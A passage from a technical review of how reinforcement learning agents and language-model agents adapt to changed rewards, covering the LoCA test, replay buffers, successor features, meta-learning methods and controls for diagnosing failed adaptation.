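The second row shows why the researchers wanted a new measure. That planner learned much more slowly than Sarsa from scratch, but it still applied the changed reward everywhere. Despite its high Atari scores, MuZero needed further training on a simple task after seeing the change. It did better than Sarsa, although 2,240 is the lowest result from six reported settings, and the others ranged from 2,460 to 6,120. The researchers couldn't measure LoCA regret for PlaNet, another agent with a learned model, because it couldn't solve Mountain Car.

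### Why later researchers dropped the regret measure

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) judged the original version insufficient because its score depended on arbitrary choices, such as the starting area for evaluation and the time limit. Also, if actions sometimes have random effects, even a perfect agent may end up at T1 by accident, so its regret isn't 0.

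Their main objection concerned phase 3, where the agent can visit the whole environment again. Almost any reinforcement learning method can adapt there, and its speed depends on how it explores, how it represents the environment, and its model. An agent with a regret of 2,000 is therefore not necessarily closer to applying local information everywhere than one with a regret of 7,000.

The simplified test measures an agent's average reward in phase 2 from starting points across the whole environment and compares it with the best possible. An agent passes if it gets close to the best in both phases 1 and 2, and fails if it does so only in phase 1. If it doesn't get close in phase 1, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 becomes an optional check on whether the agent can learn the new task at all.

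A yes-or-no verdict is appropriate here because average reward can rank failed methods misleadingly. In Wan and colleagues' gridworld, Sarsa failed but kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1. Two model-based methods also failed but scored lower, because they mostly moved back and forth and reached neither end point.

### How a planner can fail

Wan and colleagues compared three simple planners that performed about equally well in phase 1. Only one passed. It learned a model of what each action does in one step, then repeatedly picked a cell at random and recomputed its value from those of its neighbours:

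$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{x} P(x \mid s,a)\, V_{\text{old}}(x) \Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the learned reward for action $a$ in cell $s$, $P(x \mid s,a)$ is the learned probability that the action leads to cell $x$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Because the planner updates cells that the agent hasn't visited recently, the lower value of T1 spreads outwards one cell at a time.

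The second planner used the same model but updated only the cell where the agent was. During phase 2 that was always a cell near T1, so all other values stayed out of date. This can explain why the agent moved back and forth. Suppose the last cell outside the boundary still has a value of 3.54, the cell behind it has 3.43, and the first cell inside has fallen to 0.91. At the boundary the agent turns back, because 3.43 is more than 0.91. One step later it turns around again, because 3.54 is the highest value nearby.

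The third planner learned to predict two steps ahead. The second step depends on the agent's usual behaviour, and in phase 1 the agent usually headed for T1. Its model therefore predicted that a step towards T2 would be followed by a step back, and planning with that model couldn't find the way to T2. Van Seijen and colleagues had already found that LoCA regret rose as models predicted further ahead, from 1,680 for one step to 24,870 for two and 34,770 for five. The five-step model was the best of the three when learning from scratch, so a design that speeds up learning on one task can make an agent worse at applying a changed reward.

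Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn neural network models from camera images. PlaNet searches its model for good actions, while DreamerV2 trains its policy on experience simulated by the model. The task was to move the tip of a two-jointed arm to one of two targets and keep it there. Both agents did well in phase 1 and failed in phase 2.

Both agents train their models on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. After the change, a large buffer still contains many old samples in which T1 gave a reward of 4. In a later experiment with such a buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of phase 2, still above the reward of 2 at T2. A model would learn to predict 2.5 from equal numbers of old 4s and new 1s. The average would fall below 2 only if more than two-thirds of the T1 samples were new.

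Clearing the buffer when the reward changed caused a different failure. The prediction for T1 became correct, but the network trained only on experience near T1 and forgot what it had learned about the rest of the environment, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The agent could no longer predict the reward at T2, although nothing had changed there.

With the old buffer, both agents also did poorly in phase 3, when they could revisit the whole environment, so their trouble was not limited to places they hadn't revisited.

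### Forgetting only what is out of date

Wan and colleagues avoided both problems with a simpler agent, a modified version of linear Dyna, which is an older method that learns a model and plans with it. The agent came close to the best possible reward in phase 2 of Mountain Car. Each of its predictions relied on a few features specific to a small region, so learning about T1 barely affected predictions elsewhere. A version of the agent that used neural networks failed.

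Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, got neural networks to pass the test by changing which samples the replay buffer discards. When an ordinary buffer is full, it discards its oldest sample, wherever that came from. Theirs limits the number of samples from each neighbourhood, and a new sample in a full neighbourhood replaces the oldest one there. New experience at T1 therefore replaces the old samples with a reward of 4, while the samples from T2 stay in the buffer.

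The agent needs to know which states are close together, but camera images that look alike may show places that are far apart. The researchers therefore trained a separate network, using random exploration at the start, to give similar codes to states one action apart and dissimilar codes to other states. Because PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences, the researchers kept the sequences for these models and erased only the out-of-date rewards.

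With this buffer, a neural network version of Dyna passed on Mountain Car and a small gridworld, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed on the arm task. DreamerV2 also passed when the targets moved between episodes. Its predicted reward at T1 fell to about 1, as it should. The buffer was also much smaller, holding about 30,000 samples on Mountain Car compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

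DreamerV2's planning method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the training data caused its failure on the arm task. But targets there were only about 25 actions away on average. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer routes may also require better planning, and that random exploration may not cover a harder environment well enough to learn which states are close.

The gridworld results also show that a yes-or-no verdict can depend on when the test stops. Agents with the two largest ordinary buffers got close to the best possible reward early in phase 2, then got worse. For a while, their buffers held enough new samples to correct T1 and enough old ones to preserve T2. Stopping the test then would have passed agents that later failed, so a test should report the whole reward curve.

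### Random rewards and newer agents

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the test harder in two ways. In one version, they drew every reward from a bell curve, with T1's reward averaging 4 before the change and 1 afterwards. In the other, they also made the area around T1 slippery in phase 2, so the dynamics changed as well as the reward.

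Their agents divided the environment into regions with similar rewards and used a separate reward predictor for each. When an agent detected an unfamiliar reward, it cleared the old samples for that region and retrained only that region's predictor. Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer agents with this design passed both harder versions, which the ordinary agents failed, and adapted faster than agents with the local-forgetting buffer.

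The added randomness was fairly mild. The bell curves had a spread of 0.5, so the old and new rewards at T1 hardly overlapped, and the agent could usually detect the change from a single sample. The design also suits this test unusually well. In every run, the agent found three regions: T1, T2 and everything else. It detected changes with a classifier trained to recognise rewards that hadn't occurred before. If T1 and T2 swapped rewards, no new number would appear, and the classifier might miss the change.

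There seems to be no published LoCA result for a clearly newer agent, such as DreamerV3. Related tests are discouraging but harder to interpret. In *Mars* (2024), DreamerV3 trained in the survival game Crafter earned 11.5 in the ordinary game, 5.3 when the terrain followed unfamiliar rules, and 1.2 when the rules for terrain, survival and tasks all differed. The rule changes went well beyond rewards, and the scores alone don't show how much an agent could have earned in the altered worlds.

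*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a failure that can occur even when the agent is free to go anywhere. After a change in a gridworld, DreamerV2's model kept predicting that lava was harmful, and the agent missed new shortcuts. DreamerV2 trains its policy entirely on simulated experience and updates it hundreds of times for each model update. A policy that learns to avoid lava in simulation won't collect the real experience that could correct the model. The LoCA test doesn't cover this problem, because phase 2 starts the agent next to the change.

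*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) still relies on the 2022 results to conclude that even if an agent learns a model and plans with it, that doesn't show it can revise outdated predictions while keeping valid ones. The paper also notes that LoCA tests only one narrow, local reward change and resets the agent after every episode.

### Storing outcomes separately from rewards

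An agent can also respond to a changed reward without planning step by step. It can store how often it expects to reach each place and multiply by the rewards when it needs a value. The simplest version is the successor representation, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines as

$$M^{\pi}(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbf{1}[s_t = s'] \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

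$M^{\pi}(s,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to $s'$ when the agent starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, with later visits counting less. If each place has a fixed reward, the value of $s$ is the sum over all places $s'$ of $M^{\pi}(s,s')$ times the reward at $s'$. An agent can learn these expected visits from experience, much as a model-free agent learns values.

Large environments have too many places for such a table. Successor features, which André Barreto and others introduced in 2016, instead store the expected totals of a few features of what happens, such as arriving at T1 or arriving at T2. If $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ is this list of totals after action $a$, and $w$ lists the reward for each feature, then

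$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$$

Suppose an agent stands between the two end points. Going left has expected outcomes of (0.9, 0), meaning 0.9 discounted arrivals at T1 and none at T2, and going right has (0, 0.8). With rewards of (4, 2), left is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and right is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. When the reward at T1 drops to 1, left is worth 0.9 and right is still worth 1.6. The agent now goes right without learning anything new about the route, and using the new reward also corrects its values everywhere else.

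This works only if the agent has stored the outcomes of going to T2. At the end of phase 1, its policy heads for T1. If it steps right once and then follows that policy, it turns around and reaches T1 two steps later than if it had gone left. With a discount factor of 0.97, the stored outcomes for right are about (0.85, 0). With the new rewards, left is worth 0.90 and right 0.85, so the agent still goes to T1. The two-step planner failed for the same reason. Barreto and colleagues solved this by storing outcomes for several policies and choosing the action with the highest value under any of them, which helps here if one of those policies goes to T2.

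The features must also include whatever the new reward depends on. An agent that has stored only arrivals at T1 and T2 can't respond to a new reward halfway between them.

Stored outcomes also become wrong when the environment itself changes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that separates this case from a reward change. People first learned two sequences of three images, with each sequence followed by a reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. They then chose between the two first images, which they hadn't seen again. An agent that stores outcomes could handle the swapped rewards, but it would still associate each first image with the old final image. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that people have shown similar difficulty.

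Zero-shot reinforcement learning extends the approach to many possible rewards. The agent first explores without reward and learns a large family of policies and their expected outcomes. Later it receives a reward function, or a set of states labelled with rewards, and picks a suitable policy without further training.

Such an agent could still fail the LoCA test if it had to infer the rewards. In phase 2, it collects new samples only from the area around T1. If it estimates the rewards from those samples alone, it has no evidence that T2 gives a reward of 2, and it may consider only T1 worth visiting. If it also includes all the samples from phase 1, the old rewards of 4 make its estimate for T1 too high. Success with a complete reward function therefore wouldn't show that the agent can combine a local change with what it already knows. An experimenter could measure the difference by testing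 the same agent twice, once with the full new reward function and once with only the rewards it observed in phases 1 and 2.

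## What happens in control tasks when the rewarded goal lies outside the training range?

In the tests with two end points, the agent had received rewards in both places before the change. Other tests set a kind of goal that the agent has never been rewarded for reaching, as when a robot trained only to run forwards must run backwards. Researchers usually test this on simulated robots such as the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and the ant, which has four legs. Each task has a target speed or place, and the reward depends on how close the agent gets to it. In most versions the agent isn't told the target and has to work it out from its rewards.

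Suppose the reward at each step is minus the difference between the actual speed and the target speed, and the target is −2 (backwards at a speed of 2). The agent loses 3 per step if it runs forwards at a speed of 1, loses 2 if it stands still, and loses nothing if it runs backwards at a speed of 2. Only the reward differs from training; the body and physics are the same. Because the test targets never occurred in training, the bounds for wrong priors give no guarantee here.

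The experiments in this section date from 2019 to 2023, and they all trained fairly small networks from scratch.

### Running backwards after training to run forwards

In *A Model-based Approach for Sample-efficient Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Landolfi, Thomas and Ma (2019) trained a half-cheetah on target speeds from 0 to 2 and an ant on speeds from 0 to 3. They then tested both on moving backwards at the same speeds.

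The method carries over a learned model of how the body moves, but no policy. For each new target, it first trains a fresh policy inside the model, without taking any steps in the real environment. This stage is called the warm-up. The new policy then collects real experience in three rounds, and both the model and the policy train further on it. Each round on the half-cheetah is 4,000 steps, or 20 episodes. Like successor features, this approach stores what actions do separately from what they are worth.

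The comparison method was model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which carries over a set of starting weights $\theta$. Training chooses these weights so that one or a few ordinary training steps on a new task are enough to do well there:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$$

Here $J$ is the expected return on the new task and $\alpha$ is the size of the step.

On the backward targets, the model-based method still did somewhat better than MAML, and its warm-up alone worked well. It had also trained on the half-cheetah for only 0.4 million steps, compared with MAML's 80 million. But the two methods had different information. The model-based agent trained inside a model, so it needed the new reward function to calculate the reward of each simulated step, while MAML had to learn about the target from the rewards it collected.

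Landolfi and colleagues also changed the dynamics. They trained an ant on two tasks, running forwards and running backwards as fast as possible, and kept the same rewards in the test. When they halved all friction, the warm-up became less effective and the agent needed real steps to adapt. When they disabled one leg, the average return was about 400, compared with about 1,000 for an intact ant. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, since an ant with three working legs probably can't run as fast. Training a specialist on the damaged ant would have shown how much of the drop was due to the injury itself.

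The learned model goes out of date when the dynamics change, but not when only the target changes. A new target can still send the robot into situations where the model has little data, such as running backward fast, so some real experience helps in that case too.

### Does further training work in the end?

A learning method is called consistent if, with unlimited data from any test task, it would find the best policy for that task. Researchers usually call MAML consistent because it keeps updating its weights by gradient descent, although deep reinforcement learning is not generally guaranteed to find the best policy. They call policies that adapt only in context inconsistent, because nothing ensures that a frozen network can correctly use a history from outside its training range, however long it is.

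*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this label predicts what happens with a large but limited amount of data. It compared MAML with two methods that adapt through memory, RL², which failed the odd-and-even-arm test, and VariBAD. In VariBAD, a separate network summarises what the agent has learned about the task and passes the summary to the policy. The researchers ran both memory methods with frozen weights, and again with further training of all the weights on the test task.

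In the navigation tasks, a point starts at the centre of a circle and must find a goal on the edge. Training goals lie in one quarter of the circle and test goals in another. The reward is minus the distance to the goal or, in the sparse version, zero unless the point is near the goal. In the half-cheetah task, the researchers divided the speeds from −3 to 3 into six equal ranges, trained on one and tested on the others. They also ran two harder tests. One changed the task from matching a speed to running as far as possible in a given direction. The other changed the body from the half-cheetah's to the ant's, or the reverse.

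They scored each method by

$$\frac{R_{\text{adapted}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

where $R_{\text{scratch}}$ is the return of the same kind of agent after training on the test task from random weights. A score of 1 means that the agent ended up as good as if it had started afresh, and 0 means that it was no better than an untrained network. Further training lasted between 2 and 10 million steps, depending on the task. These are averages over all the pairs of different training and test ranges:

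| Method | Navigation | Sparse navigation | Half-cheetah speed | Speed to direction | Change of body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², trained further | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, trained further | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

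The frozen policies barely adapted. Two of their scores were clearly negative, probably because they headed for the quarter where the training goals had been. A point that goes to the wrong side of the circle ends up 2 units from the goal, while one that stays near the centre is only 1 unit away.

Further training mostly fixed the frozen networks' failure, and VariBAD then did about as well as MAML on most tasks, so the failure doesn't mean the networks had lost the ability to learn. However, each result is an average of only three runs. The score also uses the best return at any point on a smoothed learning curve, so it wouldn't show whether a policy learned the new task and then got worse.

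MAML failed completely on sparse navigation because it explored only towards the training goals. It never received a reward, so its gradients stayed at zero. The safe-arm problem therefore also occurs in a method that counts as consistent. The memory methods did somewhat better, apparently by luck. VariBAD's summary network and value estimates kept changing even while every reward was zero, which disrupted the policy's learned behavior. In one example, a point trained to go left began to wander and sometimes ended up on the right.

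Xiong and colleagues also measured speed by dividing the number of steps an agent needs from scratch by the number it needs after the earlier training. MAML scored very highly on sparse navigation because it immediately settled on a policy that never found the goal, so the speed score is meaningful only alongside the final return.

Earlier training can make learning slower than starting afresh. On the half-cheetah, the trained agents tended to learn a new speed $b$ faster than an untrained one if

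$$|b - a| < |b|$$

where $a$ is the training speed, taking the midpoint of each range. In other words, earlier training helped if the new target was closer to the old one than to standing still. Going from 0.5 to 2.5 meets this condition, because the distance is 2. Going from −0.5 to 2.5 doesn't, because the distance is 3. If $a$ is forwards and $b$ is backwards, the condition can never hold, so by this rule the test that Landolfi and colleagues used would always put a trained policy at a disadvantage. It is only a trend, however. Agents that had learned to match a speed in one direction transferred surprisingly well to running as far as possible in the other, perhaps because they had already learned how to run.

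The amount of further training seems to matter a great deal. Landolfi and colleagues gave MAML three training steps on each new task, which used about 12,000 steps of experience on the half-cheetah, while Xiong and colleagues allowed 2 million steps of experience.

The memory methods scored higher on most tests when they were trained further on many of the new tasks instead of one. RL² went from 0.52 to 0.84 on navigation and from 0.42 to 0.71 on sparse navigation. MAML still scored about zero on sparse navigation. Some of the gain may come from longer training, which lasted 5 million steps instead of 2 million on navigation and 20 million instead of 5 million on sparse navigation. The agent trained from scratch also differed, because it too had to learn many tasks.

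When VariBAD kept training on test tasks from the training range, its performance sometimes dipped, especially on sparse navigation. The alternative is to start training only after the goals shift outside that range, which requires detecting the shift.

### Training on imagined tasks

The other remedies are meant to avoid millions of training steps in the new task. *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (Lee and Chung, 2021) prepares the policy by adding imaginary tasks during training.

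Their method, latent dynamics mixture (LDM), has one network that compresses an agent's experience of a task into a short list of numbers $m$, and another, the decoder, that predicts rewards from $m$. In the standard setup, 14 copies of the agent practise on real training tasks. Two more copies practise on imagined ones, where the decoder supplies the rewards from a weighted mixture of the 14 lists:

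$$\hat{m} = \sum_i \alpha_i m_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Mixing "go east" and "go north" should give something like "go north-east". A setting $\beta$ controls the range of the mixing weights. With $\beta = 1$, the weights lie between 0 and 1, so the imagined tasks fall between the real ones. Suppose there were only two training tasks, with target speeds of 1 and 3, and $m$ were the target speed. The imagined speeds would lie between 1 and 3 with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 2$, the weights could range from −0.5 to 1.5, so the imagined speeds could range from 0 to 4.

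In a gridworld, the decoder learned which cells had ever contained a goal and predicted a reward of zero everywhere else, regardless of $m$. Lee and Chung had to hide 70% of its other inputs at random to make it rely on $m$.

The gridworld had 18 possible goals in training and 27 new ones in the test. The agent had four episodes of 30 steps for each task. With frozen weights, LDM reached 19 of the 27 new goals on average over eight training runs. It searched the old goal cells first, then the others. Its reward on the training goals didn't drop noticeably. RL² did well on the new goals early in training but got worse as it specialised in the old ones, so the results of such a test also depend on training length.

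In three robot tasks, LDM earned more reward on the test targets than every other method that had not trained on them. But most of these targets lay between training targets. The half-cheetah trained on target speeds from 0 to 0.5 and from 3 to 3.5, and was tested on speeds from 0.75 to 2.75. A robot that accelerates to 3 passes through all the test speeds, so it can already move at them and only has to learn to hold them.

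A second gridworld test included goals beyond the training goals as well as between them. As Lee and Chung raised $\beta$, returns rose for the goals outside and fell for the goals in between. LDM therefore assumes that the new task resembles a mixture of old ones, and whoever sets $\beta$ has to guess in advance how far outside the training range the new task will be. When nothing shifts, the drawback is mostly in training, where Lee and Chung note that the agent may take longer to master the real tasks if a larger share of its tasks are imagined.

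### Relabelling old experience

An agent that has learned something about the new reward can also reuse its old data. In model identification and experience relabelling (MIER), which Russell Mendonca and others proposed in 2020, the agent adapts its model to a small amount of experience from the test task. It then replaces the rewards in its stored training experience with those the adapted model predicts, and trains the policy on the relabelled data.

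Suppose a half-cheetah was trained to run forwards at a speed of 2, and its adapted model now indicates a target velocity of −1. The reward for a stored step at a forward speed of 2 changes from 0 to −3. The reward for a step from early in training, when the robot stumbled backwards at a speed of 1, changes from −3 to 0. The old data now give higher rewards for running backwards, even though the robot has taken very few new steps.

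Relabelling old data can work only if the adapted model predicts the new rewards correctly and the data contain some useful behaviour. If the robot never moved backwards in training, relabelling can show that running forwards is bad, but it provides no examples of anything better. In a sparse task, the agent also has to find the new reward before the model can adapt to it.

According to Xiong and colleagues, MIER retrains only the part that infers the task when the test task resembles the training tasks, and also retrains the policy when it doesn't. This should limit the risk of making the policy worse when nothing has shifted, but it again depends on recognising a shift. In Lee and Chung's robot tests, MIER earned less reward after three episodes than LDM did after two. This comparison comes from LDM's developers and used very little test data, so it doesn't show how well MIER would do with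 more.

### A family of policies for different sizes of shift

LDM requires a guess about how far outside the training range the test goals will be. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) avoid relying on a single guess by training several policies, each for a different size of shift, and choosing between them at test time.

A simplified problem from their analysis shows why one policy isn't enough. An agent picks a place at random in each episode until it finds the goal, and afterwards always returns there. If it picks the right place with probability $p$, it needs $1/p$ tries on average. The best policy picks each place in proportion to the square root of the probability that the goal is there. Suppose there are 100 places, and in training the goal was always in one of the same 10. By that rule, the average number of tries is:

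| Share of goals in new places that the policy prepares for | No goals in new places | 10% in new places | 90% in new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No limit | No limit |
| 10% | 20 | 36 | 164 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A policy that prepares for no shift may search forever, while one that prepares for the largest shift takes ten times as long as necessary when there is no shift.

The full method, DiAMetR, first trains an ordinary policy and a model that generates reward functions. For each further policy, an adversary looks for generated tasks on which that policy does badly, within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the training tasks, and the policy trains on them. The experiments on shifts beyond the training range used nine policies, with $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.8. At test time, the agent uses Thompson sampling to choose among the nine policies, treating each as an arm of a bandit.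 Each pull runs one policy on one new task, usually for two episodes, and the agent gets 250 pulls.

In the main tests, the agent received a reward only when it got close enough to a hidden target. DiAMetR did better than RL², VariBAD and a third memory method on the shifted targets. Its lead grew as the targets shifted further, although its performance fell. On the training range, it did at least as well as the others. Always using the most cautious policy was worse when the shift was small, as expected from the simplified problem.

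The other methods also trained further on 250 test tasks, but their performance barely changed. This fits with the results of Xiong and colleagues, because 250 tasks come to only 100,000 steps on the ant. In a simpler task with a moving point, choosing a policy took 30,000 steps. The agent could then solve each new task from the same range within about one episode of exploration. Conventional reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps for each task, even after practice on the training tasks.

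The shifts were much smaller than a reversal of direction, as a comparison of the tests shows:

| Experiment | Training targets | Test targets |
|---|---|---|
| Landolfi and colleagues, half-cheetah speed | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |
| Xiong and colleagues, half-cheetah speed | One of six ranges between −3 and 3 | The other five |
| Lee and Chung, half-cheetah speed | 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5 | 0.75 to 2.75 |
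| Lee and Chung, ant's distance to target | 0 to 1 and 2.5 to 3 | 1.75 |
| Ajay and colleagues, ant's distance to target | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Ajay and colleagues, distance to push a block | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

For the ant in the second-to-last row, the largest test distance is 40% beyond the training range, but the area it has to search nearly doubles.

DiAMetR also relies on knowing what kind of shift to expect. Ajay and colleagues built the reward model so that every generated task has a single target and a reward that decreases with distance from it. Performance fell when they used a general-purpose model instead. The shift must also stay the same long enough to choose a policy, so a target range that kept moving would be a problem.

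The best way to build the family of policies also depends on the test. One variant trained each policy mainly on targets that the previous policies didn't cover. On the moving-point task, it succeeded nearly every time when all the test targets lay in a narrow ring beyond the training range, but it did no better than RL² when they filled a whole disc that included the training range. When there is no shift, DiAMetR's main drawbacks are the memory needed to train the extra policies and the trial runs needed to find out that the ordinary policy was good enough.

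With dense rewards, DiAMetR's advantage was smaller, and one policy prepared for a medium-sized shift did about as well as the whole family of policies. The targets in that test were rare in training but not absent. These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from searching more widely, which matters less when the reward at every step gives information about the target.

### Adding a conventional learner's estimates

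*RL3* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) gives a transformer version of RL² extra inputs and doesn't try to predict the shift. As the agent explores a new task, a conventional algorithm builds a table of what each action does and uses it to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The agent receives these estimates, along with a count of how often it has tried each action. The calculation works the same way whatever the training tasks were, and the network learns during training how much to rely on it.

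On five-armed bandits with 500 pulls, the estimates made almost no difference:

| Test machines | RL² | RL³ |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 392.1 | 393.2 |
| Shifted payout probabilities | 430.2 | 434.9 |

Each score has a standard error of 2.5 to 2.8, so even the second difference is small. Both agents also earned more after the shift than before it, because the researchers drew the new payout probabilities from a wide bell curve, which makes very generous arms more common. Bhatia and colleagues describe the bandits as a check that the extra inputs do no harm.

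The benefit was larger in 13×13 gridworlds, where the agent had 350 steps to find a goal and then improve its route. RL³ earned significantly more than RL² on the original grids and on all five altered versions. When moves no longer slipped sideways at random, it earned 80% more, probably because the estimates become accurate faster when actions have predictable effects. However, that version and several of the others changed the dynamics. The version closest to a shifted goal range put every goal in a corner. Each comparison used the middle one of three trained networks, tested on 1,000 tasks.

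When nothing shifted, RL³ lost no reward in these tests, but it took about twice as much computing time per task on the larger grids. Estimating values for pairs of neighbouring cells cut the extra time to 10% and kept more than 90% of the performance in most versions. RL³ needed 30% as many training rounds to match RL² on those grids.

Bhatia and colleagues tested only small, discrete tasks, where a table of states is practical. A robot's joint positions vary continuously, so a robot would need an approximate method. The researchers suggest a simple one but did not test it. The estimates also depend on the agent's experience. If the agent never searches outside the old range, it has no useful estimates there, and how it searches still depends on what the network learned in training.

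## What results would show that a policy fails to adapt?

A policy fails to adapt to a reward shift if the best action has changed, the agent could have learned this from its observations in the time it had, and it didn't change its behaviour accordingly. A drop in reward doesn't show that any of these conditions holds, because the new tasks may offer less reward or the agent may have had no way to detect the change.

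Before running any policy, an experimenter can work out whether the best action has changed, and can then see from the agent's choices whether its behaviour has changed. It is harder to establish that the agent could have learned about the change, and most of the controls in the table are meant to check this.

| Other explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks are harder | Train a specialist on them | The specialist also scores badly |
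| The agent had too little information or time | Run a classical algorithm on the same observations, and give the policy a longer run | The algorithm does no better, or the policy switches later |
| The agent never tried the better action | Put samples of that action in its history | The policy switches once it has them |
| The reward values are unfamiliar | Rescale the rewards while keeping their order | The policy switches after rescaling |
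| The agent's beliefs changed but its choices didn't | Compare its predictions with its choices | Its predictions favour the new best action |

A policy whose beliefs changed but whose choices didn't has still failed to adapt. Comparing the two only helps to locate the failure.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a gridworld that gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent but earn nothing. The agent was trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always present, and tested on 200-step episodes. After the first 25 steps, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters, which makes shields useless, but this agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A specialist trained on 200-step episodes collected more apples and fewer shields, so the longer task does not explain the failure.

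However, a specialist can do well without learning anything from its rewards. If lever B is better on every test machine, it can always pull B. UCB or Thompson sampling has to find the better lever from the rewards, so if it succeeds in the same number of pulls, the rewards contained enough information to find that lever. JafariRaviz and colleagues made this kind of comparison between language models and simple heuristics, and the heuristics did better with the same number of queries. On one search task, the models often settled early on a local maximum and spent most of their remaining queries near it.

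A fair reference policy is harder to build for more complex tasks. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) builds one for a simulated importer that reorders stock for 26 weeks while six hidden conditions, such as demand and port congestion, keep changing. The reference estimates each condition by exact Bayesian inference from the same weekly reports that the language-model agents receive. If it had direct access to the hidden conditions, an agent's shortfall against it might mean either that the agent failed to detect a problem or that it detected the problem and didn't act. The reference still has one advantage over the agents because it is given the true probabilities of each change, while they get only a description in words.

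When long runs are too expensive, researchers sometimes look at suffix failures instead. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) argues that an agent with many early suffix failures would be unlikely to find the best arm in a longer run. This is plausible but not certain. In the earlier example of an unlucky start, the UCB teacher that Chen and colleagues used would eventually return to the better arm, while the formula their model learned probably wouldn't, but a 300-pull test couldn't distinguish the two.

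An agent may also fail to adapt because it has no samples of the better action. On five-armed bandits with misleading labels, Austin and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B had tried only 1.1 arms on average by the ninth turn, with a normalised regret of 0.97. The model had almost no information about the other four arms, so this result doesn't show whether it would have ignored it. To find out, an experimenter can start the episode with a recorded history that includes the better arm. If the policy then switches to that arm, it can use evidence but needs to explore more to gather it.

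Having the data doesn't guarantee a good choice, though. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately. Even with tools and summaries, the language models they studied were worse than a simple linear regression at exploiting the data.

Rescaling payouts can change which arm is best, even if the payouts stay in the same order. Suppose one arm pays 10 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0, while another always pays 0.8. The first arm is better, with a mean of 1. If the experimenter reduces the 10 to 2 but keeps the 0.8, the payouts stay in the same order, but the first arm's mean falls to 0.2, so the second arm is now better. Dividing every payout by the same number avoids this.

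### Beliefs that change without the choices

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared beliefs with choices in three language models that had to cross a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles while observing only the neighbouring cells. A linear probe, a simple formula that reads a prediction from a network's internal activity, was trained to estimate how far each move would leave the model from the goal. In 34% to 58% of the situations evaluated, the probe's estimates identified the best move but the model chose a different one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

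A probe may find information that the network never uses. When Luo and colleagues pushed the models' activity in the direction the probe reads, the models' choices changed only slightly and inconsistently. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), a model has still failed to use available information if an accurate estimate is easy to read out but its actions don't reflect it. That seems right for deciding whether a policy failed, but repairing the policy requires finding something that does affect its choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with a different adjustment, which they learned from how the models' activity naturally varies with the value of an action. On a simulated shopping site, this kind of steering raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.358 to 0.452.

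Asking a model what it believes is simpler, but *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* warns that its answers may be plausible yet have no causal connection to its internal computation. Deb and Krishnan graded the explanations their agents had to write with every order. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 correctly named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. But they scored between −0.23 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 is a fixed rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is the Bayesian reference.

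Two of the four agents did worse than the fixed rule, even though they named problems slightly faster than the others and ran out of stock least often after a correct diagnosis. They did respond, but their responses apparently cost more than the shortages they prevented. A test of adaptation therefore has to check both whether the agent's behaviour changed and whether the new behaviour is any good.

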